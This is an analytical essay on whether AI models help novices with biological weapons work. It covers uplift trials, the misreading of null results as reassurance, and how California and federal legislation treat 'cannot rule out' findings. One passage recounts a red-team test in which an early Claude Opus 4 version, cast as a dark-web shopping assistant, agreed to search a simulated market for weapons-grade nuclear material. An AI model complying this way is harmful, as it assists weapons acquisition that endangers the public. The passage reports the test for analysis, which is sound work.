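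The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, to complete the core tasks, but only four did. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so anyone who had expected novices to succeed often with AI was right to reconsider. The forecasters had also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, from 12% to 27%, and the trial's confidence interval still includes that figure. A reader could reasonably worry less about novices making viruses with 2025 models in eight weeks and still be unsure whether AI had doubled their small chance of success.

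The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a fivefold laboratory uplift in a future trial to correspond to only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the completed trial's results and one another's forecasts.

METR calls the trial very informative but cautions against using it as a general verdict on safety. The trial addressed one threat, a novice learning laboratory skills, and did not test whether AI helps teams of experts. It may also have underestimated what the models can do, since many participants were slow to learn how to use them and 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

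A second trial from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems instead of laboratory work. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the combined picture from the two trials "nuanced and useful". Someone who read only one of them could conclude that AI barely helps novices with biology, if it was the laboratory trial, or that AI makes them dangerous, if it was the computer-based one.

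One possible explanation for the trials' differing results is that AI supplies knowledge but cannot supply tacit skill. Some readers took the laboratory result as confirmation of this. The explanation is reassuring because it suggests that better models will not make novices much more dangerous. Scientists at SecureBio object to relying on it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

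SecureBio and RAND researchers Rodriguez, Mak and Admans then checked the explanation against the trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They looked at the DNA assembly task, for which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA. This step required no manual skill, only analysis that a good model should be able to do. According to the original paper, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most seemed to have failed during the lab work.

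The laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong assembly method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% instead of the 21% that the original count implied. The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skills, since those who chose correctly may have been more capable in other ways. But it means that bad advice from the models caused some of the failures that readers had attributed to inexperience.

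If inexperience caused nearly all the failures, repeating the trial with better models would probably give a similar result. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. The models in the original trial were already ageing when the results came out. Active Site had added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, with Opus 4.1 added only four days before it ended.

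## Why is "no evidence" so often heard as reassurance?

Statisticians warned against taking null results as good news long before RAND and OpenAI published theirs on AI and bioweapons. The best-known warning is a short note for doctors, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995). Altman and Bland objected to calling a medical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the trial showed there was no difference, when usually it has only failed to show one.

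### What a null result leaves open

An official who says "there is no evidence that A causes B" may mean that nobody has looked, that a study was too small to find much, or that a large study found nothing. The wording is the same in all three cases, but only the last should reassure anyone.

Suppose researchers test whether a new painkiller causes heart attacks by giving it to 1,000 people for a year and a dummy pill to another 1,000. Thirteen people on the painkiller have heart attacks and ten on the dummy pill do, which is not a significant difference. A second team repeats the study with 100,000 people in each group and also finds no significant difference.

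| People per group | Heart attacks, painkiller and dummy pill | Ratio, with 95% confidence interval | What this could mean for a million users a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 and 10 | 1.30 (0.57 to 2.95) | From 4,300 fewer heart attacks to 19,500 more |
| 100,000 | 1,010 and 1,000 | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.10) | From 700 fewer heart attacks to 1,000 more |

Both teams could truthfully report no evidence that the painkiller causes heart attacks. But the small study's results are about as consistent with a drug that doubles the risk as with one that has no effect, and they cannot rule out a near tripling. The large study's results make an increase of much more than 10% unlikely.

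*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, describes the equivalence test, in which researchers decide how large an effect would matter and then check whether their data exclude effects of that size. If a regulator would accept up to a 20% increase in heart attacks, the large painkiller study would pass the test and the small one would fail.

Finding no cases of harm does not show that the risk is zero. The paper *Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three". If an event never happens among *n* people, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/*n*. A study of 3,000 people with no cases of illness is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 60,000 cases in a country of 60 million.

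Altman and Bland's example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

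The same mistake can hide a benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had statistically significant results, so doctors were slow to recognize the value of the main drug, streptokinase. When researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

Some null results do justify reassurance. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* re-examined 43 null results that the New England Journal of Medicine published in 2015. On average they gave strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, but the strength varied widely, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence. A reader who knows only that a result was null cannot tell whether it came from a trial with thousands of patients or from a study like RAND's, with 12 teams.

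### How often researchers make the mistake

*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles that each discussed a non-significant result of their own. The articles came from ten psychology journals and were published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. Murphy and colleagues estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. They had expected the mistake to become rarer over time, but could not show that it had.

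The researchers applied a strict standard, counting even soft statements, such as that two groups were "similar". Where an article discussed several null results, they chose the statement that best showed how the writers understood them. Explicit claims about people in general, not just those in the study, appeared in 54% to 62% of articles. Earlier surveys with different methods and journals found the mistake in 38%, 63% and 72% of articles.

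None of the 599 psychology articles stated how large an effect would have to be to matter, which makes it hard to defend "no effect" as shorthand for "no effect large enough to matter". Medical journals also publish unqualified claims of no effect. Of 50 trials with non-significant main results that four leading journals published between 2017 and 2020, 28 had abstracts concluding that the treatments did not differ. Only one abstract acknowledged any uncertainty.

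These surveys show what researchers write, and the wording might only be careless. McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious*, tested how researchers think. They described a study in which patients in group A lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and those in group B lived 7.5, then asked which group of patients in the study had lived longer on average. The answer is group A whatever the p-value, because the question concerns only the people in the study. But when the p-value was above 0.05, researchers often answered as if the groups had lived equally long.

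In McShane and Gal's surveys of researchers in fields from epidemiology to economics, a substantial majority ignored or undervalued non-significant evidence. They made this mistake less often when they had to make a decision, especially one with personal consequences. The pair found the same tendency among statisticians in a later paper, *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017).

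Experts disagree about the remedy. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2019), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, want researchers to stop using a cut-off, because sorting results into "significant" and "not significant" encourages people to treat the two as completely different. *Statistical significance and its critics* accepts that this mistake is common but recommends keeping the test and explaining the mistake better. Either remedy would help only if it reached people who never read the original study.

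### What other readers make of it

Statistical training seems to cause part of the problem. *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a linguistics blog post, quotes McShane and Gal's finding that undergraduates without such training were less likely than researchers to make these errors. The undergraduates could see that 8.2 is more than 7.5 and had not learned to disregard the difference. But they had the numbers in front of them, whereas newspaper readers usually get a researcher's conclusion, including any mistake in it.

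People rarely take "not significant" to mean exactly zero. *The significance fallacy in inferential statistics* describes experiments in which participants guessed the size of the effect in two studies. When the result was non-significant, only 6% guessed zero for one study and 3% for the other, but about 60% guessed a very small effect. That guess is sensible if the study was large, but if it was small, the effect could easily be larger.

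Newspapers seldom report null results. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* looked at which medical findings newspapers covered. They covered 53 initial studies, all of which had found an effect, and none of the 174 initial studies with null results. Of the 103 follow-up studies they covered, 14 had null results.

People were already worried about AI and bioweapons, which probably made RAND's and OpenAI's results newsworthy and may also explain why readers find such results comforting. Someone who asks "is it safe?" and hears "there is no evidence of harm" will reasonably assume that this answers the question, and that the speaker would have said so if nobody had looked properly. The three cases below, which predate concern about AI, show what can happen when that assumption is wrong.

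### British beef before 1996

In 1986 British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Scientists first thought it would behave like scrapie, a sheep disease not known to harm people. After a cat developed a similar illness in 1990, they began to take the risk to humans much more seriously. That year the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly fed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter.

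According to the BBC, the later inquiry found that officials answered each public concern with the same refrains, "there is no evidence that BSE is transmissible to humans" and "it is safe to eat beef". Together, these made the lack of evidence sound like the reason beef was safe. But the lack of human cases proved little, because the human form of the disease takes years to appear. The better reason was the government's ban on using the cattle parts most likely to carry the infection in human food. According to The Independent, Lord Phillips, who led the inquiry, said officials had not always explained this.

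By September 1994, new research had significantly changed scientists' assessment of the risk from BSE, as Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* recounts. But officials kept repeating that beef was safe, sometimes without qualification. In August 1995 Altman and Bland listed BSE among the public health questions on which people often cited an absence of evidence, and asked whether anyone could be comfortable that this meant little or no risk. Three months earlier, 19-year-old Stephen Churchill had died of the human form of the disease. In March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease had appeared, probably because people had eaten infected beef.

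The BSE Inquiry reported in October 2000, when more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government had not hidden the growing knowledge about BSE, but had not told the public that human infection now seemed more likely. The Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* reported that the inquiry cleared ministers of deliberately lying, but said their campaign of reassurance, meant to prevent panic and protect beef exports, was a mistake. Lord Phillips, who chaired the inquiry, described the campaign's aim as "sedation". One witness called it "leaning into the wind", meaning that officials were trying to counterbalance alarmist news coverage.

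The main fault was officials' wish to calm people, which led them to leave out the limits of what they knew. The phrase "no evidence" made this easier because it doesn't express a degree of risk, so officials could use the same sentence in 1994 as in 1990 even though scientists had become more worried. Their silence may also have slowed the research. The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* argues that outside scientists could have contributed more if the government had shared its findings.

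### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when the government's commission on major risks met there on 31 March 2009. A local technician had alarmed residents with unofficial predictions of a large earthquake. The seismologists at the meeting saw no reason to treat the small earthquakes as a sign of a large one. According to the minutes, they considered a major earthquake unlikely in the short term but could not exclude it.

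Residents heard something different from Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong, since small tremors release far too little to prevent a large earthquake. Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives later testified that some victims would normally have spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but stayed inside because officials had reassured them.

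In 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that they assessed the risk poorly and gave residents misleading information, though many reports said the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that judgment in 2015.

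The scientists' wording in the minutes was defensible. The failure was that nobody publicized it as prominently as De Bernardinis's false reassurance. Before the meeting, in a phone call that investigators recorded, the head of the civil protection agency described the meeting as a media operation to reassure residents.

### The World Health Organization, January 2020

On 14 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of the new coronavirus in Wuhan. The WHO qualified this statement carefully, calling the investigations preliminary, identifying who had carried them out, and denying only that the evidence was clear.

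At a press briefing the same day, Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, said that limited transmission between people was certainly possible. The WHO had also just published advice for health workers based on experience with related viruses that do spread between people. Someone who read only the tweet would not have known about her statement or the advice. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading from person to person.

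The WHO's critics made the tweet central to their case. When President Trump announced in April that he was suspending American funding, he accused the organisation of repeating Chinese misinformation that the virus was not communicable. The tweet had not said that, but Trump made the mistake Altman and Bland had warned about, treating a lack of evidence for transmission as evidence that there was none.

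In 2021 an independent panel that the WHO had set up at its member states' request concluded that the WHO could have advised countries to assume, as a precaution, that the virus was spreading between people. The panel's criticism is more about what the WHO left out than about whether its tweet was accurate. The evidence that the WHO wanted to calm people is weaker than in the other two cases, since one of its own experts was warning reporters that day. The tweet summarised the evidence, but health ministries needed to know what to assume while the evidence was poor.

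### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit what they do not know. In a 2001 House of Commons debate on the BSE report, one speaker said the government had not trusted the public to understand complex questions of risk and uncertainty.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether telling people that a figure is uncertain reduces their trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher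 or lower. All participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce trust in the writers or in the number, but these are null results too, so the confidence intervals matter. The interval for trust in the writers ran from a loss of 0.18 points to a gain of 0.24, which is good evidence that any loss was small. The interval for trust in the number ran from a loss of 0.43 points to a gain of 0.01, so a modest loss was quite possible. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their four online experiments, they did find a small but significant loss of about 0.15 standard deviations in trust in numbers that came with a range. The loss from a verbal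 statement was more than three times as large, at 0.55.

People also considered the number much more uncertain after reading the sentence than after seeing the range. The range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" left readers to imagine the size of the error. The single word "estimated", used in place of the sentence, did not reduce trust, but people did not notice that it expressed any uncertainty.

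The results held up reasonably well outside the first experiment. A later experiment used migration figures, a more divisive subject, and people's views on immigration did not change how they responded to the uncertainty. In another, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty, but they did not differ significantly from other readers in their trust in the figure or the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to COVID-19 with an international experiment on 10,519 people. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

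These findings are encouraging for anyone who can give a range, but less so for AI developers, because "cannot rule out" is a verbal statement without a number, the kind that reduced trust the most. The experiments also used routine statistics that put nobody in danger, and they measured trust immediately after people had read the text. None tested what happens when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. Van der Bles told the Nuffield Foundation that reporting uncertain estimates as absolutes may backfire if people end up feeling misled. According to the Health Foundation's summary of the BSE inquiry, the campaign of reassurance left the public feeling betrayed.

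## How have lawmakers and their advisers used these findings?

Lawmakers began citing developers' tests for weapons uplift in 2025, when California was deciding how to regulate the largest AI models. Some of their advisers garbled the results or made them sound more certain than they were. The laws have handled uncertainty better, because most of them require developers to publish their findings, which a developer can do without knowing whether its model is over a capability threshold.

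### Anthropic's verdict in the California report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large models to assess them for catastrophic dangers and add safeguards before release. He then asked a group of experts to develop a better approach. Their final report appeared on 17 June 2025, less than a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

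Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 "as it could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Taken literally, this means that Anthropic added the safeguards because they might be unnecessary. Anthropic had written the reverse, that it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The reversed statement is also true, because Anthropic could not determine whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. But the company acted because it could not show that Opus 4 could do without them. Many readers probably corrected the sentence without noticing the mistake, since only the correct version makes sense as a reason. The slip is easy to make because "not needed" adds a third negative to the two in "cannot rule out". Anthropic had also described its decision as "a precautionary, provisional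 action", which would have been harder to get wrong.

Bommasani and colleagues cited the Opus 4 verdict to support their claim that evidence of AI models contributing to weapons risks for novices had grown, even since they published a draft in March 2025. Several of their other examples do not support this well. OpenAI's rating of Medium risk and Anthropic's warning that its next model might need stronger safeguards both came in late February, before the draft. Google's warning about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model concerned cyberattacks. The best evidence for the claim was the Opus 4 verdict and an April statement from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

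Counting the Opus 4 verdict as evidence was fair, since Anthropic had been able to rule out that its earlier models had reached the threshold. But the verdict alone does not show how much the evidence had grown.

Elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues were more careful, calling the evidence for such risks "inconclusive". They followed the International AI Safety Report, a large research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in listing AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". Because of this uncertainty, they recommended that California adopt policies that would produce better evidence, such as public reports from developers, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

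Senator Scott Wiener left out the word "unclear" when he quoted experts on AI risks in support of SB 53, a narrower bill than his earlier SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, includes his statement. Wiener wrote that the experts had "emphasized the growing evidence for risk of severe harm" and then quoted their list of risks, including biological attacks. The experts had also written, without that qualification, that the evidence had grown, but the list he quoted came from a sentence in which they called the evidence unclear.

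### The uranium claim

Bommasani and colleagues also claimed that Opus 4 "has demonstrated" weapons-related capabilities, including helping users "source nuclear-grade uranium", and cited Anthropic's model report. Anthropic did not publish the results of its nuclear weapons tests, so the claim most likely rests on a transcript in the report's section on the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions.

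For that test, Anthropic told an early version of Opus 4 to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where people trade illegal goods. A tester then asked it to find weapons-grade nuclear material. The model agreed and searched a simulated marketplace, but reported that nobody was openly selling any. It offered a few vague leads and found sellers of low-grade radioactive materials, such as uranium ore and parts from smoke detectors. Anthropic then changed the model's training and reported that the finished Opus 4 would behave this way only "very rarely".

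The transcript shows that the early model failed to refuse, but not that any version of Opus 4 could help somebody obtain the material, because the market was imaginary and the search found no weapons-grade material even there. The programmer Simon Willison had described the episode accurately in May, writing that an earlier, unreleased version was "trying to help find" the material on a simulated dark web. The California report presented this attempt by a test version as a demonstrated ability of the released model.

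An American magazine's summary of the California report repeated the claim as new evidence about what AI in general can do, without mentioning the test. Ukranews, a Ukrainian news outlet, relied on that summary for its story *AI can help create bioweapons and extract uranium*.

| Source | Biological weapons | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could not rule out that Opus 4 significantly helps people with basic training | An early version searched a simulated market and found no open sales of weapons-grade material |
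| Bommasani and colleagues | Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards "were not needed" | Opus 4 has demonstrated that it can help users "source nuclear-grade uranium" |
| Ukranews, text | AI is "close to" allowing untrained people to create them | AI is "already able" to help users find it |
| Ukranews, headline | AI "can help create bioweapons" | AI can help "extract uranium" |

"Extract" may be a translation error, but it changes the claim from finding a seller to mining or refining the metal. The headline's claim about biological weapons omits the words "close to", which appear in the text.

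Ukranews also attributed to the California experts an estimate that Claude 4 could help terrorists create a bioweapon or start a pandemic. The experts' passage on Opus 4 mentions neither terrorists nor a pandemic. Both details come from an interview Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave TIME in May. By June, Ukranews had presented his worst case as a finding by advisers to a state government and left out his caveat.

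### "The first AI model to demonstrate"

Even specialists can make an unresolved finding sound settled when they write for policymakers. Steven Adler, who had led this kind of testing at OpenAI, wrote *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) for the law and national security site Lawfare. He called Opus 4 "the first AI model to demonstrate a certain level of capability related to bioweapons". In the next sentence, he explained that Anthropic could not rule out that the model significantly helps ordinary people make bioweapons.

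The two sentences are consistent if "a certain level of capability" means the level at which testers can no longer rule out the danger. Opus 4 was the first Claude model to reach that level. But most readers would assume the phrase meant the threshold itself, especially since Adler later referred to Anthropic "crossing this threshold". He also wrote that the company had "concluded that extreme harms are possible". That is accurate if "possible" means Anthropic did not know whether they could happen, but it sounds as though the company had discovered that they could.

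Further on, Adler acknowledged that Anthropic might be "mistaken about the risk". This treats the verdict as a positive claim about the risk. Anthropic had said only that it did not know whether Opus 4 reached the threshold, so it would not have been mistaken if later tests had put the model well below it.

Adler's main argument was about other companies. He wrote that competitors usually match a leading model within months, and that some of them, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, let anyone download their models. Nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that people run on their own computers. Safety testing in the United States was also voluntary, so a less careful company could skip it. He wanted a law requiring testing, perhaps with a minimum testing period, and agreements with other countries, including China.

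Adler's argument for required testing holds whether or not Opus 4 was over the threshold, because he argued that testing is useful when nobody knows which models are dangerous. His prediction that widely available systems will soon help ordinary people develop bioweapons needs more support. It assumes either that Opus 4 already has the ability or that models will keep improving until one does. The second is plausible, but an inconclusive finding about one model cannot establish it.

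### What California's law requires

The committee staff who analysed SB 53 in July 2025 used unresolved verdicts more carefully than Bommasani and colleagues had. They quoted two word for word from the California report, OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement and Google's finding that it was "possible" that a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach the company's critical level for cyberattacks. The staff did not claim that either company's model had crossed a threshold. They argued that because developers judge danger by comparing their models with thresholds, the public should be able to see those thresholds.

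Wiener agreed to amend the bill so that developers would have to publish their thresholds, test results and the reasoning behind their conclusions. The reasoning would have been especially useful to readers of a "cannot rule out" finding, because it can show which way the evidence leans.

For biological weapons, the staff relied on weaker evidence, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students tested whether chatbots could help untrained people create pandemic pathogens, and within an hour they had the names of four candidates and instructions for making them. The Assembly committee mentions no comparison with what the students could have found through a search engine, which would be needed to measure uplift. The staff hedged, writing that chatbots might enable such attacks "at least in theory".

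By September, when the bill was nearly final, Wiener had narrowed it. According to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the largest developers would have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Its list of provisions no longer included two July amendments, which would have made developers publish the reasoning behind their conclusions and tell the state's attorney general when a model first crossed certain thresholds. Under the notification rule, Anthropic could have argued that it had nothing to report about Opus 4, because it had not determined that the model had crossed any threshold.

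Newsom approved the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's definition of a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the signed law, quotes its requirement that developers explain how they identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The words "could" and "risk" allow for an inconclusive finding. A developer in Anthropic's position must publish what it found, but it does not have to decide whether the model is over the threshold.

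SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. An honest "cannot rule out" statement should therefore be legally safe, even if many readers misunderstand it.

Whistleblower protection depends on stronger evidence. An employee who reports a danger to the authorities is protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. In the July version, it was enough to believe that the activities posed a catastrophic risk. An employee who knows only that the tests were inconclusive might struggle to meet the final standard.

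CalMatters' public guide, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, misstated the law's definition of catastrophic risk, describing it as a model that "demonstrates the ability" to cause such harm. Under that definition, developers could leave every unresolved verdict out of their reports. Some news stories had made the same mistake about test results, presenting a possible danger as a proven one.

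Other laws and bills also avoid making developers' duties depend on a proven ability. In July 2025 the Assembly committee compared SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had just passed. The two bills defined risks similarly and required developers to publish a safety plan, but New York's also required independent audits. By default, the European Union's AI Act treats a model as posing a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever its weapons tests show, although regulators can take such tests into account.

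### Too little evidence to regulate?

Opponents of these laws could draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In its July analysis, the Assembly committee reported the opponents' view that the evidence was "still too limited to justify regulation" and that early rules could hold back innovation. Newsom had made a milder version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

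As the committee presents them, neither argument refers to the null results that RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, and neither depends on treating a null result as an all-clear. Saying that the evidence is too weak to justify regulation is a claim about who has the burden of proof. It becomes an all-clear only if the speaker also concludes that the danger is small, which Newsom did not. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

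Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger an AI model adds to that of older technologies such as search engines. For weapons, this is the same idea as uplift, which the RAND and OpenAI studies had tried to measure. A lawmaker who applied this test to the two studies should have concluded that nobody knew whether the models added risk, because both studies found no significant added risk but were too small to exclude a moderate one.

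SB 53 includes marginal risk in its definition by excluding the danger from information that a model provides if the same information is publicly available in a similar form. A developer could use a null result to argue that its model falls under this exception, and RAND's observation that troubling answers mostly repeated what was already online would support that argument. The argument would be weaker for a model that helps users fix their own failed experiments, because no website contains advice on one person's particular mistake.

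Both the California experts and the committee quoted a passage from Bengio's review that calls the choice an "evidence dilemma". The passage describes two possible mistakes without saying which is worse. Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities improve suddenly.

### When could the US government block a model?

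The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would give the government the power to stop a release, but the government would have to decide how much doubt is enough to justify doing so. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was still in committee that September.

Like SB 53, the bill would require developers to publish their risk assessments and the results. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines catastrophic risk much as California does.

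| Power or duty | What the bill requires | Would an unresolved verdict be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report on a new model | Publication of risk assessments and their results | Yes |
| Provisional order, for up to 45 days | A "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk | Possibly |
| Final order, for 90 days and renewable | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with its factual basis | Only with a good argument that the risk already exists |

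The Secretary would have to find a risk, which is easier than proving that a model has the ability. If there were a 20% chance that a model could help novices cause a pandemic, many people would call that a material risk, even though the model probably could not help them. The developer would reply that "imminent" means harm is about to happen. The Secretary could answer that, under the definition, a risk can be present today even if the harm would come years later. But the bill does not specify how probable the harm must be, so the courts might have to decide.

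Safeguards would complicate the case because Anthropic's finding on Opus 4 concerned the model without them, while an order under the bill depends on whether the developer's actual use or release of the model presents the risk. The bill allows the Secretary to limit an order to releases that lack particular safeguards. A "cannot rule out" finding would support that kind of order much better than a complete ban, and the order would require roughly what Anthropic did voluntarily.

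Anthropic's 2025 policy left the burden of proof with the company, but the bill places it on the Secretary, who has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order" if the developer asks for a hearing. The same test results could therefore trigger a company's safeguards but be too weak to support a government order.

Independent organisations would help to supply that evidence, because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed one to review their safety measures. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a reviewer that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The summary also says the bill would override closely related state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so developers' duty to publish unresolved verdicts would come mainly from federal law.

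### Demonstrated abilities and blocked misuse

By one lawyer's account, a demonstrated ability changed minds in Washington. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials had spent the preceding months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. During those months, Anthropic and OpenAI were already treating some of their models as potentially able to help people make biological weapons. The order of events does not prove that Mythos caused the change, but a model that had found thousands of security flaws was harder to dismiss than one whose developer could not rule out that it would help someone make a biological weapon.

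Lawmakers then extended their concern to other weapons. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting an AI safety bill. Cruz said its purpose was to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Developers had published inconclusive findings on biological weapons and had often withheld their results on nuclear weapons.

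By then lawmakers could also consider actual attempts at misuse, such as the request for help with a more transmissible chikungunya virus that Anthropic said it had blocked. The new rules in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but help with a weapon counts as one only if it results in harm, so neither would require Anthropic to report a blocked request as an incident. Lawmakers may therefore learn about attempted misuse only when a company chooses to publish it, while they see "cannot rule out" findings with every major release.

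### Acting on a risk that may not exist

Lawmakers do not misread a "cannot rule out" finding when they act on it. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, the government should act even if the developer has not confirmed that ability. Anthropic itself acted on an unresolved finding. But the exact wording still matters, because the right action depends on how likely the danger is.

Suppose that releasing a model over the threshold without safeguards creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million. A model below the threshold causes no loss. The government can require safeguards, which cost $5 million and halve the risk, or block the model, which removes the risk but costs $35 million in lost benefits.

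If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the net benefits in millions of dollars are

safeguards: 50*p* − 5

blocking: 100*p* − 35

| Probability that the model is over the threshold | Net benefit of safeguards | Net benefit of blocking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$5 million | −$35 million | Do nothing |
| 20% | $5 million | −$15 million | Safeguards |
| 90% | $40 million | $55 million | Block |
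| 100% | $45 million | $65 million | Block |

Safeguards are worth their cost once the probability that the model is harmful exceeds 10%, and blocking the model becomes the better choice above 60%. If the true figure is 20%, the government should require safeguards even though the model is probably harmless. A lawmaker who reads "cannot rule out" as confirmation of harm would use the last row and block the model, at a net loss of $15 million. A lawmaker who treats a small study's null result as proof of safety would use the first row and give up a $5 million gain.

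These figures are invented, and other assumptions would change the answer. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000, safeguards would at best break even, however sure everyone was about the model. Someone who opposes safeguards may therefore have understood the verdict but think attacks are very unlikely. Blocking one model would also achieve less if people could download a similar one elsewhere, which was Adler's main worry.

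The FRONTIER Act already calls for this kind of reasoning. It defines acceptable protection as enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its risks, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. A "cannot rule out" finding does not give the probability, and in this example the government should require safeguards if the probability is 20% but block the model if it is 90%.

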